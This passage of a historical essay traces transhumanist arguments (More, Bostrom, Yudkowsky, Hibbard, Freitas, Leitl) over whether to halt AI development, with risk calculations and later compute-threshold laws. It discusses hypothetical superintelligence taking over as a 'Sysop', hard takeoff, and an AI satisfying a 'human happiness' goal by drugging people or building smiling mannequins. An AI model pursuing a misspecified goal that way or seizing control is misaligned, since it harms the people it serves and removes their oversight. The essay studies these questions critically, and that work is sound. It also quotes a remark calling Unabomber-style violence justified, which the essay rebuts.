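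Bostrom also saw that the conclusion changes for someone who cares only about people who already exist. They will not live for millions of years unless advanced medicine arrives in time, so for them speed matters as well as safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, put numbers on this view. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If building the machine carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever

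(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allowed safety research to lower the risk over time, waiting was often the best policy. The best delay was usually less than ten years, and longer only if the starting risk was very high and safety improved slowly. He suggested developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, but warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

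This is the best version of More's argument, because Bostrom states how much risk he would accept for the benefits. His high limits on acceptable risk come mostly from the 1,400-year lifespan, and they depend on everyone receiving the treatment. They also allow gambles that many people would refuse. A one-in-ten chance of living 1,400 years is worth 140 years on average, so by this measure it beats a certain 40 years, despite a 90% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom reports that high risks often remain worth taking even if extra years count for progressively less. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, but a laboratory that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone else, who could not refuse as a patient can.

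Bostrom did not present the result as his overall verdict. In a note above an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the future-generations view as well, but might never write the sequel. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless called the position "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Häggström, one of the existing people whose interests the calculation is meant to serve, was 58 and feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

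The value of delay also depends on the size of the risk, which More later tried to show was small. In a 2023 essay on AI, he drew on a list of eight conditions for disaster, including that the AI be uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If each has a 70 per cent chance and all eight must hold, the probability of disaster is only about 6 per cent. Wood (2023) objected in *The rise of AI* that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, so their probabilities should be added. More replied under the post that he had been uneasy about multiplying. He accepted Wood's method for AI risks as a whole but not for the particular scenario he had been discussing. He also denied wanting AI as fast as possible. He favoured holding its makers liable for harm, which would slow them down somewhat, and opposed a central AI regulator because he expected the industry to capture it.

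More's remark about survival does not depend on the size of the risk. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances, he wrote, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and emotional and spiritual progress. He was right that people reasonably risk their lives for other things. But people have to be alive to search for knowledge, so anyone who values progress has a strong reason to value survival too. More himself objected to ageing because it kills people one by one, and extinction would kill the same people sooner. His remark makes sense only if the alternative to risk is permanent stagnation, and Joy was not proposing to end all research.

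Other transhumanists ranked the two differently. Rubin quotes Bostrom's statement that global security is "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project", and observes that a project that had to wait for it might be delayed for a very long time. In an online debate in January 2026, described in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More kept to his view, arguing that everyone is dying of old age and that advanced AI could help. Yudkowsky, who had once shared his enthusiasm for AI, now wanted a treaty to stop it.

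### Book burners, hippies and Neville Chamberlain

More made several unflattering comparisons, though he did not name Kaczynski. He placed Joy in a "centuries-old procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge, and said Joy should have been explicit about their methods, such as burning books. Joy had mentioned Pandora's box, and More added Eden, the Tower of Babel and Icarus. He called relinquishment a fantasy worthy of "the most blinkered hippies of the '60s". He also hoped Joy would never become a successful Neville Chamberlain, referring to the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler.

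The comparison with censors has some substance, because Joy did want to limit what scientists could study and publish. But governments already kept weapons designs secret without burning books, and few people considered them theocrats. The comparison with Chamberlain is weak because he relied on a promise from Hitler that he could not enforce, while Joy wanted inspectors. The reference to hippies is only mockery. The religious stories are about people whom God or the gods punish for reaching too far, whereas Joy feared accidents, terrorists and competition from machines.

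More could have used Kaczynski instead, as Clark had on the Institute's own mailing list. On 14 March Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, went further and wrote that if Joy was right that humanity was heading for destruction, campaigns like Kaczynski's "could be considered completely justified". Finney's argument leaves out a step, because a bombing campaign would also have to be likely to prevent the destruction, and seventeen years of Kaczynski's bombs had not slowed computing. Even so, his point was more damaging than Clark's, because he claimed that Joy's beliefs could lead to violence, while Clark had only noted a resemblance.

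More posted to the list and probably knew of these remarks. He may have thought the comparison unfair, or unwise because his ally Kurzweil had quoted the same passage before Joy did. Either way, he would have objected to relinquishment just as strongly if Joy had never heard of Kaczynski. That counts against the idea that the Unabomber was the main reason transhumanists rejected Joy's proposal.

It does not show that such associations were harmless. People in More's circle would have hated being compared to censors and appeasers, and anyone who proposed a ban on AI would have risked those comparisons by asking governments to restrict research, even if they never quoted Kaczynski.

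### Transhumanists who partly agreed with Joy

Opinion in the movement was broader than More's essay suggests. In the March thread, one subscriber, who claimed to favour far-out technology as much as anyone on the list, was glad to see Joy's view aired and shared some of his concern. Others proposed restrictions of their own.

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, set out to measure the danger of grey goo. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) cited Joy's essay among the recent discussions that made such a study necessary. "Ecophagy" was his word for replicators eating the biosphere. He imagined a machine of about 70 million atoms that needed 100 seconds to build a copy of itself. The population's mass would multiply about 2.7 times every 100 seconds, and it would use up the carbon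 in all living things after 76 such periods, or just over two hours.

Heat would make the machines detectable. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it releases so much energy that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about twenty months to finish. Faster ones would be hotter and easier for satellites to spot. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for a defence, though sometimes with little time to spare. Airborne replicators living on sunlight and carbon dioxide could go from blocking 1 per cent of the sunlight to nearly all of it in about three and a half hours.

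Freitas's defences consisted largely of more nanomachines. Inspecting every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year would take roughly 10<sup>21</sup> of them. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but raised several concerns. The most serious was that such a system would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, so grey goo could have destroyed the world "ten times over" before anyone built it. Yudkowsky quoted this with approval. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to More, who also relied on defences being ready first.

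Freitas proposed defences, but his first recommendation was "an immediate international moratorium" on experiments with free-living artificial replicators made from non-biological parts. Computer simulations could continue. The moratorium was narrower than Joy's proposal, but it would still have halted a line of research worldwide. Freitas was a nanotechnologist who thanked Merkle and Yudkowsky for comments on his drafts, so people in the movement could evidently call for a ban in the spring of 2000, at least a narrow one supported by calculations.

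James Hughes, a sociologist on the left of the movement, wanted strong government instead. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) called Joy's essay a "Luddite jeremiad" and said that it had added weight to a growing neo-Luddite movement. He then spent several pages agreeing with Joy that the dangers were real and warranted "dramatic action". He used the Luddite label for Joy's remedy, but accepted most of his diagnosis.

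Hughes rejected bans because he thought the record of arms control showed that governments would not adopt them for technologies that also do good. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which he credited with slight progress, monitors civilian reactors while looking for secret weapons programmes, so countries can accept its inspectors and keep their power stations. A complete ban would also stop research on vaccines and other defences, and a society without advanced technology would be less able to survive a natural pandemic or an asteroid impact.

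Hughes wanted international agencies with the power to verify that countries obeyed the rules and to punish those that did not. More's objection to Joy largely applies to this plan too. Hughes himself described how the United States and Russia had refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear sites, and how weak the United Nations was at enforcing anything. His plan gives governments a better reason to join than a ban would, since they could keep the benefits of the technology. But an agency strong enough to regulate AI everywhere could also enforce a ban on its most dangerous forms, so the two proposals differ less in feasibility than Hughes implied.

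Eugene Leitl, another regular on transhumanist mailing lists, came closest to Joy on AI. In an April 2001 message that Yudkowsky quoted in reply, he argued that AIs that were powerful, growing exponentially and subject to evolution would be dangerous whatever their goals. He asked the others whether they habitually let their children play "soccer on a minefield". Leitl wrote that Joy was "right on the money", and although he made fun of the word "relinquishment", he wanted people to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky answered that slowing down would increase the danger.

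Leitl was asking for a delay, and More's moral argument is weakest against that request. Leitl did not say how anyone would enforce the delay or know when people were ready. But he could openly take Joy's side among transhumanists, and Yudkowsky replied with an argument about probabilities and did not call him a Luddite.

### The campaign against "neo-Luddites"

Some of the Extropy Institute's leaders wanted to do more than write replies. Around the beginning of September 2000, Greg Burch, a lawyer and the Institute's vice president, discussed the Turning Point Project, a coalition that bought advertisements in the New York Times against genetic engineering, economic globalisation and "megatechnology". He warned that the opponents of science were much better organised than its supporters. Burch thought that Kurzweil and Moravec were increasingly addressing people who already agreed with them,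 while Joy and Jeremy Rifkin, a veteran campaigner against biotechnology, were reaching a wide public. He feared a backlash strong enough to delay the technologies that transhumanists had come to see as more or less inevitable.

The result was the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, which Natasha Vita-More announced at the Institute's Extro-5 conference in San Jose in June 2001. Angelica (2001), in *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites*, reported that Pro-Act would take on neo-Luddites "ranging from Bill Joy to Greenpeace", as well as Rifkin's foundation and the Green Party. More, who had kept the word "Luddite" out of his essay, was one of Pro-Act's founders. But the "neo-Luddite" label may have been Angelica's, since Vita-More (2001), in *ANNOUNCE*, wrote of "anti-biotechnology groups" and people who feared technology, and mentioned neither Luddites nor Joy.

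The mood at the conference was combative. According to Reason's *Live from Extro-5*, the novelist Greg Bear asked who had the right to tell people that they could not live a long time and have beautiful children. Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the web version of Freitas's paper calling for a moratorium, drew applause for saying that opponents of these technologies had "the blood of billions" on their hands. A psychiatrist from Alcor, a company that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, advised the opponents to get therapy. Bradbury's accusation turned More's moral argument into a charge of mass killing. He was talking about lost medical treatments, but the accusation would apply just as well to someone who wanted to delay AI.

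Vita-More was more conciliatory. She had spoken to leading figures at Greenpeace, the Green Party and Rifkin's foundation before the conference, and told Angelica that many of their concerns were "valid to a degree". Pro-Act planned to survey the groups it opposed and publicly counter their inaccurate claims. Its first project was a moderated email forum. Mike Lorrey welcomed "counter-luddite activism" and suggested chapters on university campuses, which could use student activity fees. Samantha Atkins asked what exactly the plan was.

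In February 2004 the Extropy Institute tried again with a two-week online conference, the Vital Progress Summit. According to the Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), the summit targeted *Beyond Therapy*, a report in which George W. Bush's bioethics council questioned the use of medicine to enhance healthy people. It also targeted the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before scientists have fully established it. The Institute promised to reply with a "ProActionary Statement", to collect links to sympathetic organisations and, later, to provide teaching materials for schools and colleges. Max More developed the reply into his Proactionary Principle, which starts from a presumption in favour of the freedom to innovate. The press release was about medicine and biotechnology, and did not mention Joy or artificial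 intelligence.

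## The 2001 argument that anti-technology campaigns would harm AI safety

On 15 June 2001, the same month Vita-More announced Pro-Act, the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document of more than 200 pages on how to build a "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky used this term for an AI that would help people, would not harm them, and would stay that way as it improved itself. Nearly all of the document is about design, but in a short policy chapter near the end, Yudkowsky argued that campaigns against AI could not succeed and would make a Friendly AI less likely.

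Yudkowsky agreed with Joy about the danger. That February he had told a mailing list that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" and that only the remedies were unworkable. In the policy chapter he called AI an existential risk, and noted that Bostrom had ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct.

Yudkowsky claimed both that nobody could stop AI and that asking people to stop it did harm. Either claim could be true without the other, since a campaign's chance of success doesn't determine how much harm it does. The claim that AI can't be stopped is a reason not to campaign against it, but only the claim of harm is a reason to oppose people who do.

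### Who "we" are

Joy had written repeatedly about what "we" must relinquish. Yudkowsky answered that using the word assumed "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". He thought it would be easier for everyone to agree to end world hunger than to agree not to build AI. Max More had made a similar objection the year before, but Yudkowsky added an argument about computers.

Yudkowsky first separated technologies that matter only when many people use them from "catalytic" ones, which change the world as soon as anyone succeeds. Cloning and genetically modified crops belong to the first kind, and he found it at least vaguely plausible that a hostile public could keep them rare. AI and advanced nanotechnology are catalytic, so a ban would have to stop every developer. He expected faster computers to reduce the ingenuity needed to build AI, putting it within reach of countries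 that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually someone might create it by accident. He argued that only a worldwide halt to progress in computing could prevent this, and suggested that anyone who thought such a halt possible should first abolish nuclear weapons as a test case.

The test is harder than the task Joy set. Nuclear powers would have to give up weapons they own and rely on, whereas no government in 2001 had an intelligent machine to give up. World hunger is also a poor comparison, because ending it takes money and work from a great many people, while halting AI requires restraint only from those able to build it. If building it requires rare equipment, few people can do it. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends mainly on his forecast that cheap computing would increase the number of developers until nobody could monitor them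 all.

Twenty-five years later, the most capable AI systems still came from a small number of very rich companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the state's law on the most powerful models applies to only a handful of actors. For at least those twenty-five years, a government that wanted to police a halt would have had to monitor far fewer places than Yudkowsky expected. He may yet prove right about the lone hacker, since computing keeps getting cheaper.

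### How a campaign could backfire

Yudkowsky thought that if the public turned against AI, the most probable cause would be "a technophobic panic reaction". Frightened people would imagine machines that want to dominate humans, like those in *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2*. He called this the "adversarial attitude" and thought it came from assuming that a machine would have the motives evolution gave people. People with this attitude want to restrain the machine, and will ask for unbreakable commands like the laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's stories.

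Yudkowsky expected such commands to be worse than useless as legislation. His design relied on an AI that wanted to be good and could correct its programmers' mistakes about what goodness was. He thought legislators would see that freedom as a "loophole" and close it. He also doubted that they could enforce the theory even if they understood it. An inspector can check whether engineers have encrypted a replicator's blueprint, as the Foresight guidelines recommended, but not whether a programmer has grasped an idea. Yudkowsky compared this to a law requiring modular code, or code divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who did not understand the concept would write code that only looked modular.

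A panic would also hurt Friendly AI's reputation, because the public would not distinguish a project to build a benevolent machine from any other AI project. Academics and companies would then be less willing to learn about Friendly AI. If campaigners gained enough power to ban AI, open research would end, and the most advanced project would probably belong to "a fringe group, rogue state" or some other faction that cared less about making its machine friendly. Yudkowsky admitted that a panic might hamper careless projects more than careful ones, but he thought there was little else to say in its favor.

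Campaigners can damage a reputation just by getting attention, but they can drive research underground only if governments listen to them. The worst case is a ban that some countries obey and others ignore, and Yudkowsky thought a ban by the United States and most other nations was the most anyone could achieve, so his two claims are consistent. But someone who expected politicians to ignore the whole subject had much less reason than he did to fear a campaign.

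Yudkowsky also worried about a different association from the one Joy had risked. He feared that opponents of technology would count the Singularity Institute among their enemies, along with everyone else who worked on AI. He did not write that the public would mistake people who called for a halt for followers of Kaczynski. In a footnote, he predicted that "the Luddites" would "scream their heads off" even at an AI with a conscience.

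He came closer to Joy's predicament when he discussed methods. Some of the tactics used by advocates of relinquishment, he wrote, "are unethical, are destructive, promote blind hatred" when the stated goal was "informed hatred". He added that advocating relinquishment did not inherently involve these tactics and that it would be unfair to imply it did, but he expected their "fallout" to add to the damage if the movement grew.

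Yudkowsky did not name Kaczynski or say whose tactics he meant. His complaint about hatred sounds more like a complaint about propaganda than about mail bombs, though mail bombs are certainly unethical and destructive. He may have had in mind the Turning Point Project, which he had described in August 2000 as apparently the first anti-technology organisation aimed specifically at the Singularity. Another possibility is the Earth Liberation Front, whose members had set fire to offices at Michigan State University on the last day of 1999 in protest against research on engineered crops. Whichever group he meant, he expected the worst advocates of a position to do harm that its peaceful advocates could not prevent.

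In his August 2000 message about the Turning Point Project, Yudkowsky asked whether technologists should now work "quietly and unobtrusively", or could be as public as they liked because the Luddites already knew about them. He did not think these opponents would be decisive, and doubted that Congress or the public would react strongly until the first applications of AI or nanotechnology were on the market or at least working in a laboratory. By 2001 he was more worried about the timing, and thought public misinformation had a good chance of peaking "at the worst possible time", presumably when AI was close.

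Public fear of a technology can discredit everyone who works on it, including people who work on safety, but it can also create demand for people who know how to make it safe. Drexler's isolation after the grey goo alarm is the best evidence of the first effect. As an example of the second, Congress probably would not have ordered a study of self-replicating machines in 2003 if nobody had been worried. Yudkowsky gave little weight to the second effect.

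Yudkowsky allowed that campaigners could avoid most of the damage if they understood AI and warned only of realistic dangers. They would still slow Friendly AI down, but they would not spread false ideas about it. He thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a group would ever exist and did not foresee that people from his own circle might form one, though he later called for a halt himself.

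### Selective support

Yudkowsky's alternative, which he called selective support, was to pick the technology one likes and try to speed it up. A ban achieves nothing until its supporters are strong enough to pass it, whereas even the first donor or researcher to join a Friendly AI project helps a little. The Singularity Institute followed this policy by running such a project and urging other AI researchers to adopt its ideas.

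He wanted Friendly AI to come before advanced nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI could work on defences against dangerous replicators and refuse to design weapons, while safe nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe. He also wanted it to come soon. As computers improved, building an AI would take less ingenuity, but inventing a sound theory of friendliness would take as much as ever. If the world waited too long, people not clever enough to make an AI safe would be able to build one.

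He thought that, for the time being, a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one, because making an AI friendly should take less than a tenth of the programming needed for the rest of the machine. This would no longer hold once programmers had enough computing power to evolve an AI by trial and error. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten competing projects but not a hundred.

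The argument against waiting is incomplete, because people can make progress on a problem even if it never gets easier. Yudkowsky expected to improve his own theory "with time and experience". Delay is useless only if it also stops safety research. A ban might do that, since he expected it to cripple academic discussion of Friendly AI, but slower development without a ban would not.

Selective support also works best when people agree about which technologies to support. If one group speeds up Friendly AI, another speeds up military AI and a third speeds up nanotechnology, all three arrive sooner and the order may not change. Bostrom's similar proposal, differential technological development, also allowed for slowing dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky didn't include slowing because he thought attempts to slow AI would fail and do harm.

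### Sixty per cent against twenty

Yudkowsky had used numbers to make this case on 30 April 2001, in his reply to Leitl's request to "hold the horses". Yudkowsky accused Joy of an emotional intolerance of existential risk. Such a person, he wrote, would prefer a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk to a certain risk of 20 per cent. The total risk in the first case is

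0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594,

or 59.4 per cent, almost three times the risk of going ahead. The policy chapter has a similar example, in which an attempt to avoid all risk has a 5 per cent chance of success and leaves a 90 per cent risk if it fails. That comes to 85.5 per cent, again against 20 per cent.

The point about psychology is sound. Anyone who treats a 20 per cent risk and a 60 per cent risk as the same disaster will choose badly, and Joy did reject defensive shields because they would be imperfect. But Yudkowsky used the numbers as illustrations and did not estimate any of them from evidence.

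Suppose that an attempted halt succeeds with probability *p* and removes the risk entirely. If it fails, the risk is *f*, and the risk of going ahead is *g*. Attempting the halt is safer when

(1 − *p*) × *f* < *g*, or *p* > 1 − *g*/*f*.

With Yudkowsky's figures, *g* is 20 per cent and *f* is 60 per cent, so the halt breaks even when its chance of success is two-thirds. His case is stronger than his own example suggests, because he did not need to assume that relinquishment was nearly hopeless. An attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success would still leave a 30 per cent risk, which is higher than *g*.

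The result depends heavily on how much worse a failed attempt makes things. The table keeps the risk of going ahead at 20 per cent.

| Risk if the halt fails | Chance of success at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| 90% | 78% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% |

If failure left the risk at 20 per cent, an attempt with only a 1 per cent chance of success would reduce the total risk to 19.8 per cent. It would take up the campaigners' time and might delay AI's benefits, but it would not endanger anybody. The claim that campaigning does harm therefore assumes that *f* is well above *g*. Yudkowsky believed this because he thought "rogue factions" would build AI in secret, but he did not explain why that would triple the risk.

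A failed ban could triple the risk if the first superintelligence settles everyone's future. In that case, a careful project that won the race would protect people from the careless ones, and a ban that stopped it would remove that protection. Yudkowsky expected something like this. But the argument works only if the careful project would probably succeed, as his figure of 20 per cent for the risk of going ahead assumes. If that risk were 40 per cent, and the risk after a failed ban were still 60 per cent, the halt would break even at a one-third chance of success. If both risks were 60 per cent, a halt with any chance of success would be worth trying.

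Yudkowsky soon lost confidence in his own project. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising in late 2002 what his 1997 AI proposals would really have done, and wrote that "the risk I wanted to tolerate would have killed me". He had constructed "careful arguments" for going ahead at full speed, and had not said "Stop" in 2001 because he did not feel, on a gut level, that failure was possible. He also mentioned that AI researchers lost status if they admitted they were not ready to write code. He was writing about stopping only his own work. He explained that he had tolerated the risk out of youthful overconfidence and a love of technology, and did not mention any fear of being called a Luddite.

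Yudkowsky ended his reply to Leitl by refusing to slow down unless Leitl explained why that would lower the risk, in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it would raise it. The next day Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, asked Leitl what being "ready" meant. Leitl answered that people should first learn to copy their minds into computers. He expected AI to come before then, because hardware was improving much faster than programmers could make use of it, and a program that evolved by itself might take over the unused capacity. He thought people who already lived on the same hardware would be able to keep up with it. This was a reason for delay, though an extremely speculative one. Leitl admitted that the plan was "iffy", since the first people to make the change might not wait for the rest, and he still had no way to make anyone else wait.

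### Hibbard's case for a public movement

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that Yudkowsky had left out the most important safeguard. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and the corporations and governments that owned these AIs to give them aims such as profit or military power. Researchers with better intentions would work for these organisations, sell them ideas or publish ideas they could use. Hibbard thought that only "a strong public movement" could get governments to make these organisations protect everyone's interests, and he wanted an agency to monitor AI development.

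Hibbard did not want the relinquishment Joy called for. On 26 May 2003 he wrote that the public could prohibit AI, leave it unregulated or regulate it. He called prohibition technically impossible and politically unlikely, and thought unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe. He wanted a political movement more than anyone else in these discussions, but he agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could stop AI. He also thought regulation would be counterproductive until machines began to show real intelligence, which he expected to take decades.

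Yudkowsky had answered the critique on 10 May, the day after it appeared. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that nobody yet knew how to reliably give an AI any chosen set of values, so people fighting over whose values it should have were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem deeply. Hibbard replied that government workers regulated the design and operation of nuclear power stations, and that he had never said regulating AI would be simple.

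Goertzel suggested that Yudkowsky and Hibbard's real disagreement was about how quickly AI would advance. Yudkowsky was thinking of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it becomes superintelligent before anybody can react. Regulators would be irrelevant by then, and the outcome would depend on how well the first project had done its work. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, enough time for the public to become frightened and for politicians to act.

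Hibbard was right about who would build the machines, and so far he has been right that governments would have time to react. Yudkowsky was right that good intentions would not be enough, since an organisation that wants a benevolent AI may not know how to build one. But he treated accidents and selfish interests as alternatives, when selfish interests can cause accidents. Hibbard warned that even generally well-meaning institutions might "fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives", as a company might by cutting its tests short to beat a rival. Yudkowsky relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers. Talent was not a reliable protection, since by his later account he had been working on AI for years before he noticed that his own plans were disastrous.

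### One enforceable rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable" that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said every previous proponent of AI regulation had failed to do this.

Hibbard answered three days later with a draft requiring any machine that could learn and perform at least a certain number of operations per second to have "human happiness" as its only initial value. He guessed that the threshold should be about 10<sup>15</sup>. Experts in human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Applications with no prospect of becoming intelligent could get exemptions.

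Under the stricter of Hibbard's two plans for enforcement, only a government project could build such machines. The other plan would also let licensed companies build them, with inspectors in their design teams. Hibbard pointed out that computer chips were everywhere but came from relatively few factories, so governments could reserve the most powerful chips for certified computing centres, or require chips that stopped working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. Police could recruit informers, because an ambitious project is hard to hide and the people in it quarrel. Treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

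Yudkowsky attacked the value the rule prescribed. He wrote that an AI could satisfy it by drugging everybody or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. He argued that the design would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would learn that happiness involves freedom, friends and a loving family, much as a baby's simple pleasure in its mother's warmth grows into love.

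Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. A machine can fully understand what makes people happy and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted that an AI built on his idea would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, though he still rejected a similar claim about tiny smiling faces. His draft law would have required this flawed design in every powerful learning machine in the country. Yudkowsky had warned of this in the policy chapter, predicting that regulators would enforce whichever theory seemed most plausible to them.

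The rest of Hibbard's answer has held up much better, since governments began to define dangerous AI by computing power twenty years later. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* identifies President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first working example. President Trump revoked the order, but the European Union adopted a threshold in 2024. California's law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

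Hibbard's limit is out of date. By the early 2020s a single advanced AI chip could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so his rule would have covered much smaller systems than he intended unless regulators kept raising the limit. His limit applied to a machine's speed, while California's applies to the total computation used in training, and a computer running at exactly his limit would take about 3,200 years to reach California's. Companies may also try to stay just below any threshold, which Brookings describes as a possible "regulatory cliff". But these are ordinary drafting problems and do not make a rule unenforceable.

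These laws are specific and enforceable, as Yudkowsky's challenge required, but they do not clearly meet his other requirement of improving the chances of a good outcome. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Yudkowsky had expected frightened politicians to impose "completely unworkable" commands on AI designers, but state legislators have been more cautious. His doubt that a law could guarantee a Friendly AI has held up better, since nobody has written a legal test for whether a machine is benevolent.

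### Elections and superintelligence

The debate became angrier when participants began discussing voters. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy", and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins told the same list that most Americans believed in demons and barely understood simple algebra. Hibbard thought this showed contempt for ordinary people, and said it reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

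Yudkowsky was right that a vote cannot make a faulty design safe. But whether to accept a 20 per cent risk of extinction for the sake of a better future is not a technical question, and a programmer has no more right to answer it than anyone else who might die. In the policy chapter, Yudkowsky himself objected to anyone who says "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others", since the principle fails as soon as a second person says the same thing. He meant this as an argument against regulators, but it applies at least as well to a small institute that hopes to build the first superintelligence.

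Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked how the Institute meant to get its design adopted without governments, and whether it intended to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react". Yudkowsky had partly answered this in 2001. He thought a Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that would step in whenever one person tried to harm another. Its programmers would not control it, and it would choose this role only if it judged that the results would be best for everyone. It would still be a far more powerful enforcer than any agency Hibbard proposed, and people outside the project would have had no say in whether to create it.

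## Why early AI risk groups did not campaign for a halt, 2002–2022

Between 2002 and 2022, organisations that worried about AI published papers, held conferences and paid for research, but none of the main ones campaigned publicly to stop its development. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a halt was impossible to achieve and that asking for one did harm. Others gave different reasons, so fear of looking like a Luddite is one of several possible explanations.

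### Four reasons for keeping quiet

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could still decide not to campaign against it. They might think a halt is impossible, because governments would never agree to one or developers would evade it. They might not want a halt, because the world would lose the cures and wealth that a safe AI could bring, and perhaps its best protection against other dangers. They might expect a campaign to backfire, if politicians passed harmful laws or if only the careful developers slowed down and the others got ahead. Finally, they might fear that people would take them for Luddites or extremists and stop listening.

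Being associated with anti-technology extremism makes a speaker less credible. This is a different risk from a backfire, which makes AI more dangerous, but it can lead to one, for example if AI researchers ignore safety advice because they think it comes from Luddites.

| Reason | What its holders would write | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| A halt is impossible | Arguments about enforcement and rival countries | Start campaigning once a halt looks achievable |
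| A halt is undesirable | Descriptions of what a good AI would bring | Try to build AI, or help others to build it |
| Advocacy would backfire | Warnings about particular laws or competitors | Prefer measures that avoid those effects |
| Fear of association | Advice to avoid certain words or allies | Support a halt in private but not in public |

Fear of association is the hardest of these to document, since people who worry about their reputation may not say so. But Yudkowsky often wrote openly about reputation. In 2001 he worried that a panic would damage Friendly AI's good name. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he admitted that "fear of others' reactions" had helped keep him from stopping his own work, though he meant mainly the reactions of other AI researchers. If he had also feared comparison with Kaczynski, he would probably have mentioned it somewhere.

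### Bostrom on the order of inventions

In his 2002 survey *Existential Risks*, Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he doubted that bans could prevent one. He wrote that if a technology was feasible and had large commercial potential, it was probably impossible to stop people from developing it. A watertight ban would be especially difficult if developing it required no rare materials or large factories.

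The harm from violating a ban depends on the technology. A few factories that keep making ozone-destroying chemicals do limited damage, so an imperfect ban may be good enough. But a single release of nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal.

Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before many independent powers could attack.

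He listed superintelligence among the technologies whose development should be sped up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later "no matter what", and that if it came early it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which dangerous replicators existed without adequate defences. Like Yudkowsky a year earlier, he wanted it to come before advanced nanotechnology.

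The weak step is the assumption that waiting does not change the danger from superintelligence. If a year of research lowered that danger by one percentage point, and a year without superintelligence added half a point of risk from other technologies, waiting would be safer. Bostrom later made this kind of calculation, but in 2002 he did not consider how much safety research might achieve.

He argued that a halt was both impossible and undesirable. For AI, the second reason seems to have mattered more, because he was willing to stop other technologies by drastic means and so evidently did not think all restrictions were futile. He imagined a laboratory that had just built the first general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, at a time when building dangerous replicators was much easier than building defences. He wanted countries to restrict the use of assemblers until defences were ready.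 If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should threaten or use force, even if that country had attacked nobody.

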